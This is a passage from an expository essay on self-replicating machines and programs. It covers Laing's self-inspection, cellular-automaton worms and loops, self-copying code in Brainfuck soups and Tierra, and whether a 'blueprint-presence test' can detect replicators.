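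A part with nothing behind it is a tail. It records in its registers which way the worm continues, passes this on and disappears. If the worm forks there, the tail records both directions and sends them down both arms. After it disappears, each arm has its own tail and is a separate worm. The smallest replicator occupies two cells and repeatedly emits offspring to its left as it travels.

When two worms collide, the gene at the head of one passes into the other and combines with whatever is there. Morita and Imai had no rule for collisions, which in earlier models usually caused irregular behaviour or destroyed the structures.

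Sayama scattered blank parts at random over a grid of 200 × 200 cells and ran the rule ten times for each starting density. The runs ended in one of four ways:

- Nothing that replicates remained.
- Colonies of identical worms filled the grid like a mosaic.
- A dense cloud of complicated worms filled it.
- Static webs spread from closed patterns that happened to be present at the start.

The cloud usually formed at starting densities between 15% and 30%, but it also formed in a run at 10% that Sayama follows in detail. In that run, two colonies of simple worms had formed by step 108, the cloud had appeared by about step 500, and it covered the grid by step 2,000. The average length of the worms and the frequency of their branches rose after the cloud formed, then levelled off. In the crowded cloud, most genes disappeared before they could affect the worms' shape, and the form of the offspring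 depended more on the available space. Offspring in the cloud often differ from their parents, so the worms there are poor examples of replicators.

The early colonies are better examples. The scattered parts were blank, so an inspection of the grid at the start would have found no genes, yet in many runs replicators formed within about a hundred steps. The genes came from the tails, which read the shapes that the scattered parts happened to make.

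### A circuit that reads its own layout

Suthakorn and Chirikjian (2006), in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, present physical versions, which students built in a mechatronics course in 2003. Freitas and Merkle reproduce part of the assignment, which asked for control circuits made of LEGO pieces with embedded transistors, resistors and capacitors.

In the first design, a reading head moves along the circuit and reads the black-and-white code that shows each component's type. The head sends each reading into the same circuit, which opens the feeder that holds the matching part. The part slides down an incline and joins the others in an orderly array. The head moves on, and the machine makes further copies until the parts run out or the track ends. In the second design, the sensor is mounted on a table that moves in two directions, and a separate assembler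 arranges the parts. Both machines act on each reading immediately, like the variant of Laing's machine that records nothing.

For comparison, the students also built a machine on von Neumann's plan. It reads a separate code, three black or white marks at a time, and assembles one board for the new circuit and another for a copy of the code. An inspector would find this code easily. The two self-inspecting circuits have only a small set of hard-wired commands and the labels on their components. The row of labels is not a stored program, although it is also a series of black and white marks. Each label belongs to one component and shows only its type, so rearranging the components rearranges the labels too.

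The circuit only selects which feeder opens next, based on the label under the sensor. The surrounding robot comes ready-made, with its moving parts, sensor and feeders, and its mechanism puts the components in place. People have labelled the components and loaded each type into the right feeder, so the machine does not have to distinguish a transistor from a resistor.

Suthakorn and Chirikjian accept this division of labour. They compare the circuit to deer, which reproduce in a forest without reproducing the forest. If the robot counts as part of the environment, the circuit can be a replicator, but only in a very helpful environment. They do not give success rates. Their view that self-inspection is more robust and less complicated than von Neumann's method is based on watching the students build the machines. They credit the theory to Laing and others, and claim only the hardware implementation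 as new.

### Programs that copy their own file

Software makes self-inspection much easier, because a program can often read its own text. On a Unix-like system, a script can consist of one line:

`cp "$0" "$0.new"`

The command `cp` copies a file, and `$0` stands for the name of the running script. The operating system reads the file during copying. The script contains an instruction to copy and a way of naming the file, but no second version of its own text. The copy can make a further copy when something runs it, and another line in the script could do so.

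A program can also print itself from data that it contains, without reading its file. Such programs are called *quines*, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) defines as programs that output their own code. If someone adds a comment, a line that has no effect, to both kinds of program, the script copies it but the quine leaves it out unless someone also changes its internal data to match. Similarly, Laing's machine copies a change to its body, while von Neumann's does not unless its stored description is changed too.

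A running program can also copy itself from memory, as the programs in Tierra do. Programs that copy their own file or memory don't depend on Laing's construction, and they are common enough that an inspector of software would have to expect them. They are less impressive replicators than his machines, because the operating system or the processor does the reading and writing, and a file doesn't have to be assembled from parts.

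### Self-copying programs from random code

Such programs can arise without a designer. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. They move two heads along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head to the other, and control loops.

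In each round, or epoch, the computer chooses random pairs of programs, joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes, runs it and cuts it in half again. A program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs. The experiment does not reward copying, but programs that copy themselves spread because they overwrite others. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 epochs.

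One of these programs contains a short loop. In each pass, the loop moves the write head one place to the left, copies the byte under the read head to the write head, and moves the read head one place to the right. Both heads start at the first byte, so the write head's first move takes it round to the far end of the joined string. With programs of four bytes instead of 64, suppose that the replicator is *pqqp* and its partner is *wxyz*:

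| Pass | Byte copied | Place it goes to | Joined string afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 8 | pqqp wxyp |
| 2 | q | 7 | pqqp wxqp |
| 3 | q | 6 | pqqp wqqp |
| 4 | p | 5 | pqqp pqqp |

The copy comes out backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so this makes no difference. The loop reads the program's own bytes while it runs. An inspector would find the loop, its mirror image and many bytes that do nothing. The loop copies the mirror image just as it copies the other bytes and does not use it for instructions, though it might look like a stored copy.

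Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also found replicators in other languages. In a version of Forth, a single byte can replicate. It is an instruction that copies a byte from the first program to the same place in the second, and it copies itself if it is the first byte to run. A single byte has no room for a separate description, although the language supplies nearly everything the copying needs. They recount a similar result from an older experiment by Walter Fontana, in which a soup of Lisp functions often filled up with the identity function. This function returns whatever it receives, so it returns itself when it receives itself.

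Some of the replicators do use internal data. On the Intel 8080, a real processor that the team also tried, they seem always to consist of the same two bytes repeated, such as 01 C5. Starting at the 01, the processor loads the next two bytes as a number and then pushes it into memory, adding another pair to the pattern. The number is data inside the program, so an inspector could reasonably call it a stored description. On an emulated Z80, another real processor, early replicators also wrote to their partners by pushing values, but most of the time they were eventually replaced by replicators that used the processor's memory-copying instructions. Random code can thus produce both replicators that push stored values and replicators that copy their own memory.

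Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutations as with them. Runs of 128 epochs should reveal most replicators present from the start, but only three soups in 1,000 were taken over in that time. However, counting takeovers can miss replicators. When they placed one hand-written replicator in a fresh soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

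In July 2026 members of the same Google group published a follow-up with a more direct detector. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, run a program beside random bytes, then run the resulting second half beside fresh random bytes, and continue for five runs. They repeat this in parallel trials and count how many of the 64 bytes survive in at least three trials. A score of 48 or more counts as replication. The detector tests what a program does, without looking for a description. It misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position, and it gave a score of 56 to a program whose copying mechanism eventually destroys itself.

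With this detector, they measured how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one replicator:

| Where the programs came from | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| A soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
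| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps by making it easier to place the two heads exactly one program apart. Random sampling with a suitable mix of bytes therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does, which undermines the main explanation given in 2024. A replicator still needs interaction to spread through the soup. The new figures also fit the rarity of early takeovers, although the two papers used slightly different versions of the language. If one program in 29 million is a replicator, only about one in 220 fresh soups of 131,072 programs would contain any.

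These rates depend heavily on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in billions of executions of programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump. Hand-written replicators quickly took over when the team added them. The shortest they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that this length is part of the reason none arose.

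The worms, the loops and the LEGO circuit repeat Laing's point in new media. They add little to the logical case, since Laing's machine was already enough to show that the blueprint-presence test is unsound, but they do show that self-inspection is possible in simple machines and in real ones. The random-code experiments are independent evidence about the test. They also give some indication of how common replication without a separate description is, because nobody designed their replicators and most of those described work without one. The papers of 2024 and 2026 come from overlapping teams and use the same family of languages, so they count as one body of evidence. They have some support from an earlier experiment by John Koza, who, Sipper reports, found a few self-replicators among 12.5 million random Lisp programs.

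A defender of the test could reply that a program's bytes are a description of the program, which the processor or the copying loop decodes. The test would then find a stored self-description in every program, not only in the self-copying ones.

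## Physical and evolutionary limits of self-inspection

The blueprint-presence test is unsound, but it may still be useful in practice. Engineers who want a machine to copy itself will probably give it a program, so a test that finds programs would detect nearly every replicator an inspector meets. Biology gives this argument considerable support. Laing himself remarked, according to Freitas and Merkle, that no natural system seems able to explore its own structure and produce a complete description of it. Organisms have had a few billion years to evolve this method, but they use a stored description instead.

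### Why a description is easier to copy

Von Neumann's preference for descriptions rests partly on how his cellular machine reads its tape. A blank tape cell stands for 0, and a signal-carrying cell at rest stands for 1. To read a cell, the control unit sends a train of pulses round a loop that passes through it. The cell alters the pulses in a way that depends on its state, and the neighbouring tape cells do not react. This is enough for quasi-quiescence, which allows the tape to change at the point of reading as long as the unread parts stay the same.

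Suppose that the machine probes three of its own working cells, X, Y and Z. X passes signals to Y, and Y, when set off, turns Z from a blank cell into something else. The pulse sent to identify X travels on and sets off Y. Z is then no longer blank when the probe reaches it, so the copy gets a part that the original did not have. More careful reading would not prevent this error, because the reading itself causes it.

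A machine's shape also makes it hard to inspect. Its parts connect in all directions, and von Neumann thought it hard even to check off the pieces already described. If four identical girders are joined in a ring, a probe that detects only which part touches which will pass from girder to girder forever, and it cannot tell this ring from a ring of six. It has to mark the girders, which alters the original, or keep a record of where it has been, which grows with the machine. On a chain, the probe only has to start at one end and stop at the other. Von Neumann therefore let his machine copy chains directly, and Taylor points out that copying the tape is a kind of self-inspection, applied to the part that is easiest to inspect.

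McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp argue in *Who Needs Genomes?* that a machine can read a chain without taking it apart, and perhaps some flat structures from above, but that reading a solid body this way is "effectively impossible". In a cube with 100 parts along each edge, 98³ (941,192) of the million parts, or 94%, are inside.

Friedman, a critic whom Freitas and Merkle quote, raised this objection against molecular machines in particular. He thought that self-inspection might be practical in cellular automata, and also among von Neumann's floating parts if a machine could identify each part by reading a number on it. Advocates of molecular manufacturing, however, talk of "moles of parts", and a mole is about 6 × 10²³. Friedman could not see how sensors would reach the internal structure, "which is most of the machine to be self-replicated". If a mole of parts formed a solid cube, only about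 one in 14 million would be on the surface.

The NASA team preferred stored programs simply because the alternatives are more complex. According to *Theoretical Background*, the alternatives are valuable mainly for the abilities they suggest, such as self-diagnosis.

### Designs that avoid the obstacles

A chain has no interior, so Friedman's objection does not apply to it. McMullin and colleagues give RNA and DNA as natural examples of *template reproduction*, in which the offspring is copied by reading the parent itself. Chemistry can therefore copy a molecular chain link by link, though cells supply the enzymes. A chain can also make things that are not chains. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* (Ewaschuk and Turney, 2005) simulates four types of tiny machine floating in a virtual liquid. The machines bond into strands, which replicate and then assemble into flat meshes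 whose shape is determined by the order of the types along a strand. Each link is a complete machine, so these strands need a liquid that supplies the machines ready-made.

The problem of reactive originals arises only while the original is running. McMullin and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even in von Neumann's own grid, where essentially any pattern of cells can be at rest. His constructor relies on this by building the offspring in a resting state and starting it afterwards. A machine that can return to such a state can be read safely if something else is running to read it. Two machines can take turns, as in Laing's system of an active and a passive machine. This approach does not work for a machine that must keep running to stay intact, or one that would lose essential information when it stopped.

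A group of machines can also inspect its members' interiors by dismantling one of them. If one machine takes a second apart and builds two more from what it learns, the group grows from two machines to three. The outer parts come off first and must go on last, so the dismantler would usually have to record the order. This record would be a description, as in Laing's seven-step procedure, but an inspector who examined the machines before the work began would not find it. The method uses up a machine, and it fails if the parts break when separated. Still, Friedman's objection concerns sensors that must read an intact machine, and a replicator with a spare copy to dismantle does not need them.

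Labels make inspection much easier, as Friedman acknowledged and the students' LEGO circuits showed. A machine with a million components grouped into 1,000 sealed modules, each with a code on the outside, has only 1,000 codes to read. The modules must come from elsewhere, which limits where the machine can replicate, though a warehouse full of standard modules is a fairly ordinary environment.

Copying from an original can even require fewer resources. Chirikjian, who worked on the LEGO circuits, has proposed a self-replicating lunar factory that would use a railgun to scatter daughter factories across the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the components of one railgun would weigh hundreds of thousands of tons, far too much to send from Earth. The first factory would therefore bring only a few sample components, make moulds from them and cast thousands of copies in lunar metal. A mould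 copies an outer shape without any sensors, so it would suit a solid metal rail but not a motor, whose working parts are inside.

In software, self-inspection is simpler than using a separate description, the reverse of the NASA team's comparison. A program in Tierra can read any location in memory without disturbing it, and the number of dimensions does not matter. McMullin and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to use a separate description unless it has evolutionary benefits. However, a program that can reach any location may also overwrite its neighbours. This had seriously limited earlier systems, and Tierra's designer, Tom Ray, added memory protection to prevent it.

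The practical argument is therefore strong for dense, three-dimensional machines with unlabelled parts, and for machines that cannot safely stop. It is much weaker for chains and for machines made of labelled modules, and it fails for software. Even where it is strong, it depends on the designer's goals. The NASA team was advising engineers on how to build a replicator as simply as possible, but a designer who also wanted to pass a blueprint-presence test would gain something from the extra complexity.

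### Inherited damage

A self-inspecting machine passes on acquired changes, including improvements and damage. If it has improved its own arm, its offspring get the better arm. But without a stored description, it has no record of its intended design, so it has no direct way to tell a girder bent by accident from one designed to be bent. It could compare itself with its siblings, but they share any fault inherited from their parent.

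Small faults can therefore accumulate. Suppose a machine has a million parts, and each part has a one in ten million chance of going wrong before the machine copies itself. Suppose also that the faults do not prevent copying. About one machine in ten then develops a new fault in each generation. If the machines build from an undamaged tape, about nine in ten of the fiftieth generation will have no faults. If they copy themselves by inspection, the average machine in that generation will have five faults, and fewer than one in a hundred will have none.

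Tapes suffer errors too, and von Neumann's is at least twice as long as the machine it describes, but a tape does no mechanical work. The biologist C. H. Waddington, whom Taylor cites, suspected that organisms use genes for a related reason, namely that they have to combine a store unreactive enough to be reliable with a body active enough to be interesting.

Self-inspecting replicators might eventually die out, as a defender of the test might hope, but the urgent problem is their growth in the early generations. Suppose every working machine makes one copy per generation and a tenth of the copies do not work. The number of working machines then grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation, so one machine becomes about 376,000 after twenty generations, compared with a little over a million if every copy works.

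### Evolution with and without a tape

The two methods may also differ in how far their descendants can evolve. Taylor argues that von Neumann's tape confines the effects of mutation, because a change in the section for the extra device D cannot interfere with copying. Self-inspection generally offers no such guarantee, because the same parts may do both the copying and the machine's other work. A tape that lists building steps also allows mutations with effects of very different sizes, since a change to an early step can alter the whole body, while a change to a late one may only adjust a detail.

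Taylor acknowledges that von Neumann did not prove that self-inspecting machines cannot support open-ended evolution. A tape makes it easy to confine a mutation's effects to parts not involved in copying, but a careful designer can also do this without one. In Laing's machine, the optional string C can change while A, B and D go on copying as before, so C is as free to vary as von Neumann's D. Similarly, instructions at the end of a Tierra program can mutate without harming the part that copies, whether the program is classed as self-inspecting, as McMullin did, or treated as a tape, as Taylor does.

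McMullin and colleagues propose a subtler advantage of storing a description on a tape. When a machine copies itself directly, its offspring inherits any changed part as it is. A tape has to be decoded, and if the decoder can evolve, the same mutation may come to have different effects. Von Neumann had expected any change in the description of the constructor to make the offspring sterile. To test this, McMullin's group wrote a Tierra program that carries an encoded description of itself and decodes it with a lookup table, which replaces each instruction word with another. The description includes the table, so mutations can alter the table too.

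McMullin and colleagues found descendants with altered tables that bred true. When they put the description from one of these descendants into the original program, the program could not rebuild the descendant because it decoded the description differently. The decoder had therefore evolved. The results were preliminary, and the researchers did not expect such a simple recoding to affect long-term evolution. The experiment shows that a decoder can change without causing sterility, but it does not show that the change leads to more complex descendants.

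Peter Silcox, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, worried that self-inspection makes replicators less safe because it gives changes in a machine's body a direct route into later generations. One such change might disable a device whose main purpose is to prevent evolution, and all of that machine's descendants would then lack it. This worry is compatible with McMullin and Taylor's view that the tape is better for evolution, even though their view might suggest that self-inspecting replicators are safer. They are concerned with how a line of machines could keep gaining complexity, while Silcox is concerned with a single loss, and breaking a safety device is far easier than evolving a new organ.

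Encrypting the blueprint, as the early Foresight guidelines recommend, does not prevent this loss. A self-inspecting machine reads its parts directly, so if it has lost a safety device, the copy will lack it too. A designer could make the seven-step machine encrypt its temporary description, but the analyser would already have read the damaged body. The machine would encrypt the damaged design, decrypt it correctly and build it. Encryption would randomise only the errors that arose in the string between writing and reading.

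### Distributing the controls

Freitas and Merkle answer Silcox by proposing to place the controls at many sites in the machine, so that a daughter without them does not work. Merely adding spare controls would achieve much less. Suppose a machine has three receivers for a stop signal, any one of which can halt copying, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing per generation. The chance that all three fail in the same generation is one in a billion, but a machine that copies itself by self-inspection passes broken receivers on to its offspring, so the failures accumulate. A line of descent will lose all three after about 1,800 generations on average, and in a large population some lines will lose them much sooner.

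The proposal is stronger because it makes the loss fatal. A receiver might also supply the timing pulses that the motors need, so a daughter built without it would never move. One of the Foresight design guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, similarly recommends routing control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies cannot function independently.

The weak point is partial failure. If a receiver stopped detecting the stop signal but still produced the timing pulses, the daughter would work and replicate but not respond to commands. The designer could reverse the signal so that the machine runs only while it receives a signal to continue. Most failures would then stop it, but a switch stuck in the "continue" position would not. Distributed controls are useful against accidents if someone has traced the effects of each likely fault. They offer little protection from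 a designer who deliberately omits them, and they do not help the blueprint-presence test detect the machine.

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, combines several safeguards for replicating machines on the Moon, where two offspring per machine in each generation would give about two million machines after thirteen generations. One safeguard is error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to the copied information so that the machine can detect and repair mistakes. In the simplest such code, the machine writes each digit three times and goes by the majority, so 101 still counts as a 1. This works on a tape, but a self-inspecting machine has no coded original to check. Another safeguard depends on materials instead of the machine's parts. People on Earth would control the supply of sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon and which the machines would need to make certain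 magnets, silicone plastics and other necessities. A machine that lost a part would still need sodium from Earth, so this control would work with or without a tape, although Ellery and Eiben note that it would not be possible on Mars.

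## When a structure counts as a description of itself

A defender of the blueprint-presence test could make it detect Laing's machines by counting implicit descriptions too. The arrangement of a machine's own parts would then count as its description, and inspectors would look for that. Whether this repair works depends on what else contains an implicit description.

### One pattern and several decoders

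A pattern p is a description of X relative to a decoder D if

D(p) = X

where D(p) is what D builds, or works out how to build, when it reads p.

The toy version of Laing's machine wrote twelve digits about itself, 00 01 10 01 00 11. A decoder that reads 00 as g, 01 as h, 10 as j and 11 as k turns them into ghjhgk, which is the parent. A decoder with the opposite code, which reads 11 as g, 10 as h, 01 as j and 00 as k, builds kjhjkg from the same digits. A third decoder, which adds a component only when it reads three 1s in a row, builds nothing, because the digits contain no such run. Nobody could tell from the digits alone which of these decoders will read them.

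The decoder can also be a law of the environment. In E. F. Codd's 1968 cellular automaton, signals travel along paths of cells, and each signal is a state from 4 to 7 followed by a 0. When the signal 7 0 reaches the end of a path, it opens the cap there, and a 6 0 must follow to add a cell and close the end again. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, changed the transition rules so that 7 0 does all of this alone. Whether 7 0 is a complete instruction to grow therefore depends on the transition rules.

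If anything may serve as a decoder, every pattern describes everything. A decoder that ignores its input and always builds ghjhgk would make a blank tape a description of ghjhgk, although all the information would be in the decoder. A reasonable definition therefore requires the decoder's output to depend on the pattern it reads.

Laing's analyser and constructor together meet this requirement without a tape. They act as a decoder D that reads a body and builds another like it, so D(X) = X for every string X of the right components. Relative to D, the body of a self-inspecting machine is a description of itself, as the repair requires. But so is the string gggggg, which cannot copy anything.

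### Langton's loop

In Langton's loop, the description circulates as eight signals. Six of them are 7 0, and each lengthens the loop's arm by one cell. The other two are 4 0, and together they make a left-hand corner. The eight signals build one side and one corner of a new loop each time they go round. After four rounds, the arm runs into itself and closes.

Langton relied on this repetition to save space. In Codd's system, adding one cell of path takes six cells of instructions, so it is hard to see how a loop could hold the instructions for another loop of its own size. Making the loop square let Langton reuse the instructions for one side on all four, which cut them to a quarter. The instructions still did not fit until he changed the rules so that each signal did more, which moved part of the work from the description to the decoder.

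When the arm closes, the signals still travelling along it stay in the new loop and become its description. After 151 steps there are two loops.

Langton wanted a definition of self-reproduction that excluded a single cell copied by the grid's rule but did not demand universal construction, which nobody had shown any organism could do. He required a structure to use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy without interpretation. His loop meets this requirement, but it reverses the roles in von Neumann's machine, where an active interpreter works on a passive tape. In the loop, active signals work on a largely passive body.

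An inspector could point to the signals as a separate part, because the loop's body can exist without them. When a loop has no more room for offspring, it withdraws its arm and blocks the signals' path, and the signals disappear one by one as they run into the block. The "dead" loop keeps its body but can no longer replicate.

Langton's criterion would be unsound as a safety check. Laing's seven-step machine replicates but fails the criterion, because it writes a description, interprets it once and destroys it without copying it.

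### Strands, prions and crystals

Some natural replicators have no separate part like the loop's signals.

| Replicator | What the copying process reads | Does it interpret anything? | Is there a separate description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strand of RNA in a test tube | The order of the bases | No | No, the strand is the whole replicator |
| A prion | The shape of a misfolded protein | No | No, though the host has a gene for the protein's sequence |
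| A growing crystal | The arrangement of atoms at the surface | No | No |

When RNA is copied, the base A pairs with U and C pairs with G, so the strand ACGGU serves as a template for UGCCA, which in turn serves as a template for ACGGU. This copying does not use the genetic code. In a living cell, other machinery interprets some RNA strands three bases at a time to make proteins, so a strand that is only a template in the test tube could also describe a protein in the cell.

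McMullin and colleagues suggest that even a bare template carries information in one sense. We can number all the variants the process can copy and treat each parent as passing its number to its offspring. A strand of five bases has 4⁵ = 1,024 variants, so it carries ten binary digits. A row of five beads in four colours also carries ten binary digits, even though beads do not replicate.

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal molecules of the same protein take on its shape. The host's cells make these molecules, so the prion does not have to reproduce its own sequence. Some prion proteins can misfold in several ways, and each form tends to pass on its own shape, so the shape carries heritable information. Many biologists at first doubted that an infectious agent could multiply without nucleic acid. Their doubt rested on much the same inference as the blueprint-presence test, and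 that inference failed for a similar reason.

Von Neumann, whom Taylor quotes, admitted that growing crystals are self-reproductive by any naive definition, although nobody wants to count them as such. He therefore required that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo heritable mutations. This requirement suited his interest in evolution, but an inspector cannot use it. If someone adds a seed crystal to a solution that is ready to crystallise and keeps stirring it, fragments break off and seed further crystals, whether or not the crystals can mutate.

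Even when something interprets a structure, the description need not be a separate part of it. Sipper describes typogenetics, Douglas Hofstadter's formal system loosely based on DNA, in which a string encodes operations and is also the material they act on. A string can replicate by extending itself and then cutting itself in two.

### The dispute over Tierra

The programs in Tierra are a harder case, because people who agreed on how the programs work disagreed about whether they contain a description of themselves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting the system with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the *ancestor*. Short patterns of do-nothing instructions mark its beginning and end. The ancestor searches for these patterns and subtracts one's address from the other's to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of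 that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and executes a final instruction that sets the copy running.

If the ancestor occupies addresses 500 to 579, it needs to record only its starting address and length. The first copy takes 839 steps. Later copies take 813 because the ancestor does not measure itself again.

According to Taylor, Barry McMullin classed the way Ray's ancestor program copies itself as self-inspection, and Ibáñez and colleagues appear to agree. The ancestor contains only one version of its text, and the instructions it reads also do the copying. The offspring can use the text directly, without translation into another kind of structure. Ray writes that the ancestor "examines itself". He treats the processor and the operating system as parts of the physical environment, and compares his programs to early RNA-based life, in which the same molecules carried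 the genetic information and did the chemical work.

An experiment in Avida, a similar system, supports McMullin's classification. For *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa wrote a program with a separate, encoded genome and a table for decoding it. In preliminary runs, the program's descendants soon lost this arrangement and copied their own text directly. These self-copiers took over because they avoided the work of decoding. McMullin and Hasegawa were surprised that a single mutation was enough to produce one. Since the two kinds of program reproduce in different ways, it would be misleading to say that both simply copy a tape. An inspector would find a genome in the original program but not in the self-copiers descended from it.

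Taylor argues that the text of a Tierra program is a tape. Instructions in memory are inert until the operating system passes them to the processor. The running process, with its loops and jumps, then acts, and the system tracks its state in a different part of memory. Ray's figures illustrate the difference between text and behaviour, since 80 instructions produce more than 800 steps. On this view, the process is the machine, the text is its description, and the interpreter belongs to the operating system. Taylor grants that Tierra programs copy their text by self-inspection, as von Neumann's machine copies its tape.

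Both readings fit the facts. McMullin and colleagues, a group that included Taylor, later called Tierra's method template reproduction and contrasted it with reproduction from an encoded genome. The term is sensible, but an inspector still has to decide whether a template counts as a stored description. If it does not, the test does not flag the ancestor, which fills the memory in Ray's simulation with about 375 copies in some 400,000 steps. If the inspector follows Taylor and counts the text as a tape, the test flags the ancestor, but it also flags every other program, including one that only adds two numbers.

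### From explicit to implicit encoding

Taylor also compares replicators by how much of the copying machinery they describe explicitly and how much is implicit in the environment. He uses von Neumann's letters, in which A is the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and D any additional device.

| System | What the tape describes | What the environment supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine | A, B, C and D | Only the rules for individual cells |
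| A Tierra program | B and D | A and C |
| "Proto-DNA" | D | A, B and C |

Proto-DNA is Taylor's name for a hypothetical structure from which open-ended evolution could start. Its surroundings copy it, and its useful properties, such as speeding up a chemical reaction, follow from its structure without decoding. A cell that switches on its neighbours would be an even more extreme case, since there is almost nothing in it to describe.

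The scale helps explain why the dispute over Tierra was hard to settle, since the programs lie between the clear cases. It does not give an inspector a cut-off, because replication is possible at every level. If a test required a tape to describe at least the copier, for example, proto-DNA would not count as a self-description, although it can replicate. The scale also has no obvious place for Laing's machines. Taylor assumes that the tape is always explicit, because otherwise there would be nothing to inherit and evolve, but a self-inspecting machine passes on its body directly.

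### Symbols and matter

In *The Physics of Symbols* (2001), the systems scientist Howard Pattee distinguishes more sharply between genetic symbols and the physical construction they control. The symbols are *rate-independent*, so reading a tape at half speed gives the same machine, whereas the speed of a chemical reaction can change what it produces. They are also *energy-degenerate*: different sequences have about the same energy, so physics does not favour one message over another. The code that relates the symbols to what they stand for is arbitrary, so in the toy example 00 could stand for k as easily as for g.

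This gives a principled reason to call von Neumann's tape a description but not a crystal, whose atoms settle where their energy is low. RNA copied as a template is like the tape in that its bases can come in many orders of similar energy. It is also like the crystal, because chemistry fixes which base pairs with which, so no arbitrary code is involved.

Pattee also called one kind of self-reference *semantic closure*. As McMullin and Hasegawa explain it, a machine like von Neumann's carries an encoded description of its own decoder, written in the code that this decoder implements. Changing the code in the description but not in the decoder would produce offspring with the wrong parts. A self-inspecting machine avoids this problem because it has no encoded description that must match a decoder.

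Pattee holds that evolution requires symbols to be separate from the construction they control. *Life and Reference* notes that it is then hard to see how life could have evolved in the first place. One natural answer is that simpler replicators without a code came first. If so, replication does not depend on symbols, even if the later growth of complexity does.

Pattee's distinction would make the blueprint-presence test more precise, but not sound. At rest, one of Laing's self-inspecting replicators contains components but no symbols that stand for the whole machine, so the test would clear it.

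### The dilemma

The argument against the repair has four premises:

1. To apply the test, an inspector needs a rule for deciding which structures are stored self-descriptions.
2. The rule either requires a separate part that encodes the design or accepts any structure from which a decoder could recover the design.
3. Some of Laing's machines have no such separate part before they start, and they can replicate.
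4. If the parts of an object and their connections are open to inspection, a decoder could recover its design from the object itself.

Under the narrow rule, the test is unsound because it clears the machines in the third premise. Under the broad rule, every object that can be inspected contains its own description, even a brick, so the test clears none of them and is no use to the inspector.

The third premise survives the objection about the routine wired into Laing's seven-step machine, since that routine describes only part of the machine.

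The fourth premise has exceptions, since some objects are sealed or break when anyone examines them. The broad rule might allow the test to clear a few of these, but an inspector would have little reason to trust the result, because a sealed object may contain a tape that its own machinery can read but the inspector cannot.

That leaves the second premise, which assumes that there is no useful rule between the narrow and the broad one.

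### Rules in between

One possible criterion is causal. A structure counts as a description of a machine if changing the structure would produce a corresponding change in the machine's offspring. Langton's signals meet this criterion, as do the bases of an RNA strand, the shape of a prion and the optional string C in Laing's machine. A spanner fails because it has no offspring. The criterion works well for identifying what carries the information in a known replicator, but it can't serve as a test for replication because the inspector must already know whether the design can have offspring.

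A more promising rule counts a structure as a description only if some reader in the design or its environment can reach the structure and a constructor can act on what the reader finds. This rule no longer counts a spanner in a drawer, but it does count a self-inspecting machine. It also gives sensible results when the answer depends on the surroundings. A printed page in an empty room is not a description of itself, but it becomes one beside a machine that automatically copies every page it finds, including the copies it makes.

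The rule has to count readers outside the design, or it would miss an RNA strand copied by an external enzyme. It also has to count readers that don't exist yet. Laing's seven-step machine has no analyser at rest, because A builds one after the machine starts. The inspector would therefore have to work out which readers the design could build, and which readers those products could build in turn.

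Even then, the test would be unsound in some environments, despite the rule. The fuse-inserting robot can replicate without anything reading its structure, so the test would clear it.

The rule could work in environments where copying requires a reader, but finding a description would not be enough, because almost any object has a structure that some possible reader could use. The inspector would also have to find out whether the design and its surroundings can produce a reader that reaches that structure, and whether a constructor would then build a working copy.

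## Compressed and computed descriptions

A machine can replicate from a description that it stores only in part. It computes the rest after it starts, so an inspector who searches the machine before it starts won't find a complete description. Lee and Thatcher each published a Turing machine of this kind in 1963, and Thatcher applied the idea to self-reproducing machines in 1970.

### Inferring the emitter

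As *Theoretical Background* explains, Thatcher's machine has circuits that write a description into its memory when stimulated. We call these circuits the emitter, E, and the rest of the machine F. The description, a string w, covers all of F but not E.

F gets the missing part by examining w. Lee and Thatcher made the emitter, E, so simple that F can deduce its structure from its output. Suppose E is a row of components that each either write a digit or move one place to the right. If w begins 011, E must begin with "write 0, move, write 1, move, write 1". F can work out the rest of E in the same way, without inspecting E. F then writes the description of E beside w, and the machine can continue as von Neumann's does.

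If w has 1,000 digits, E has 1,000 writing components and 999 moving ones. With a four-digit code for each component, the description of E takes 7,996 digits. The machine has therefore computed a description nearly eight times as long as the 1,000 digits it stored.

*A machine that prints its own description*, a course page from Lawrence University, has an exact version for Turing machines. Let P(x) be a machine that erases its tape and prints the string x. Let B be a machine that reads a string w, works out the description of P(w), and writes it in front of w. If ⟨B⟩ is the description of B, then running P(⟨B⟩) followed by B changes the tape as follows:

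blank → ⟨B⟩ → ⟨P(⟨B⟩)⟩ ⟨B⟩

The last string describes both machines. As in von Neumann's scheme, there is no circle, because B works for any w.

Such machines can be small. Thatcher's self-describing machine had 2,532 instructions. In *Some small self-describing Turing machines*, Margenstern and Rogozhin (1998) reduced this to between 206 and 275, depending on the encoding.

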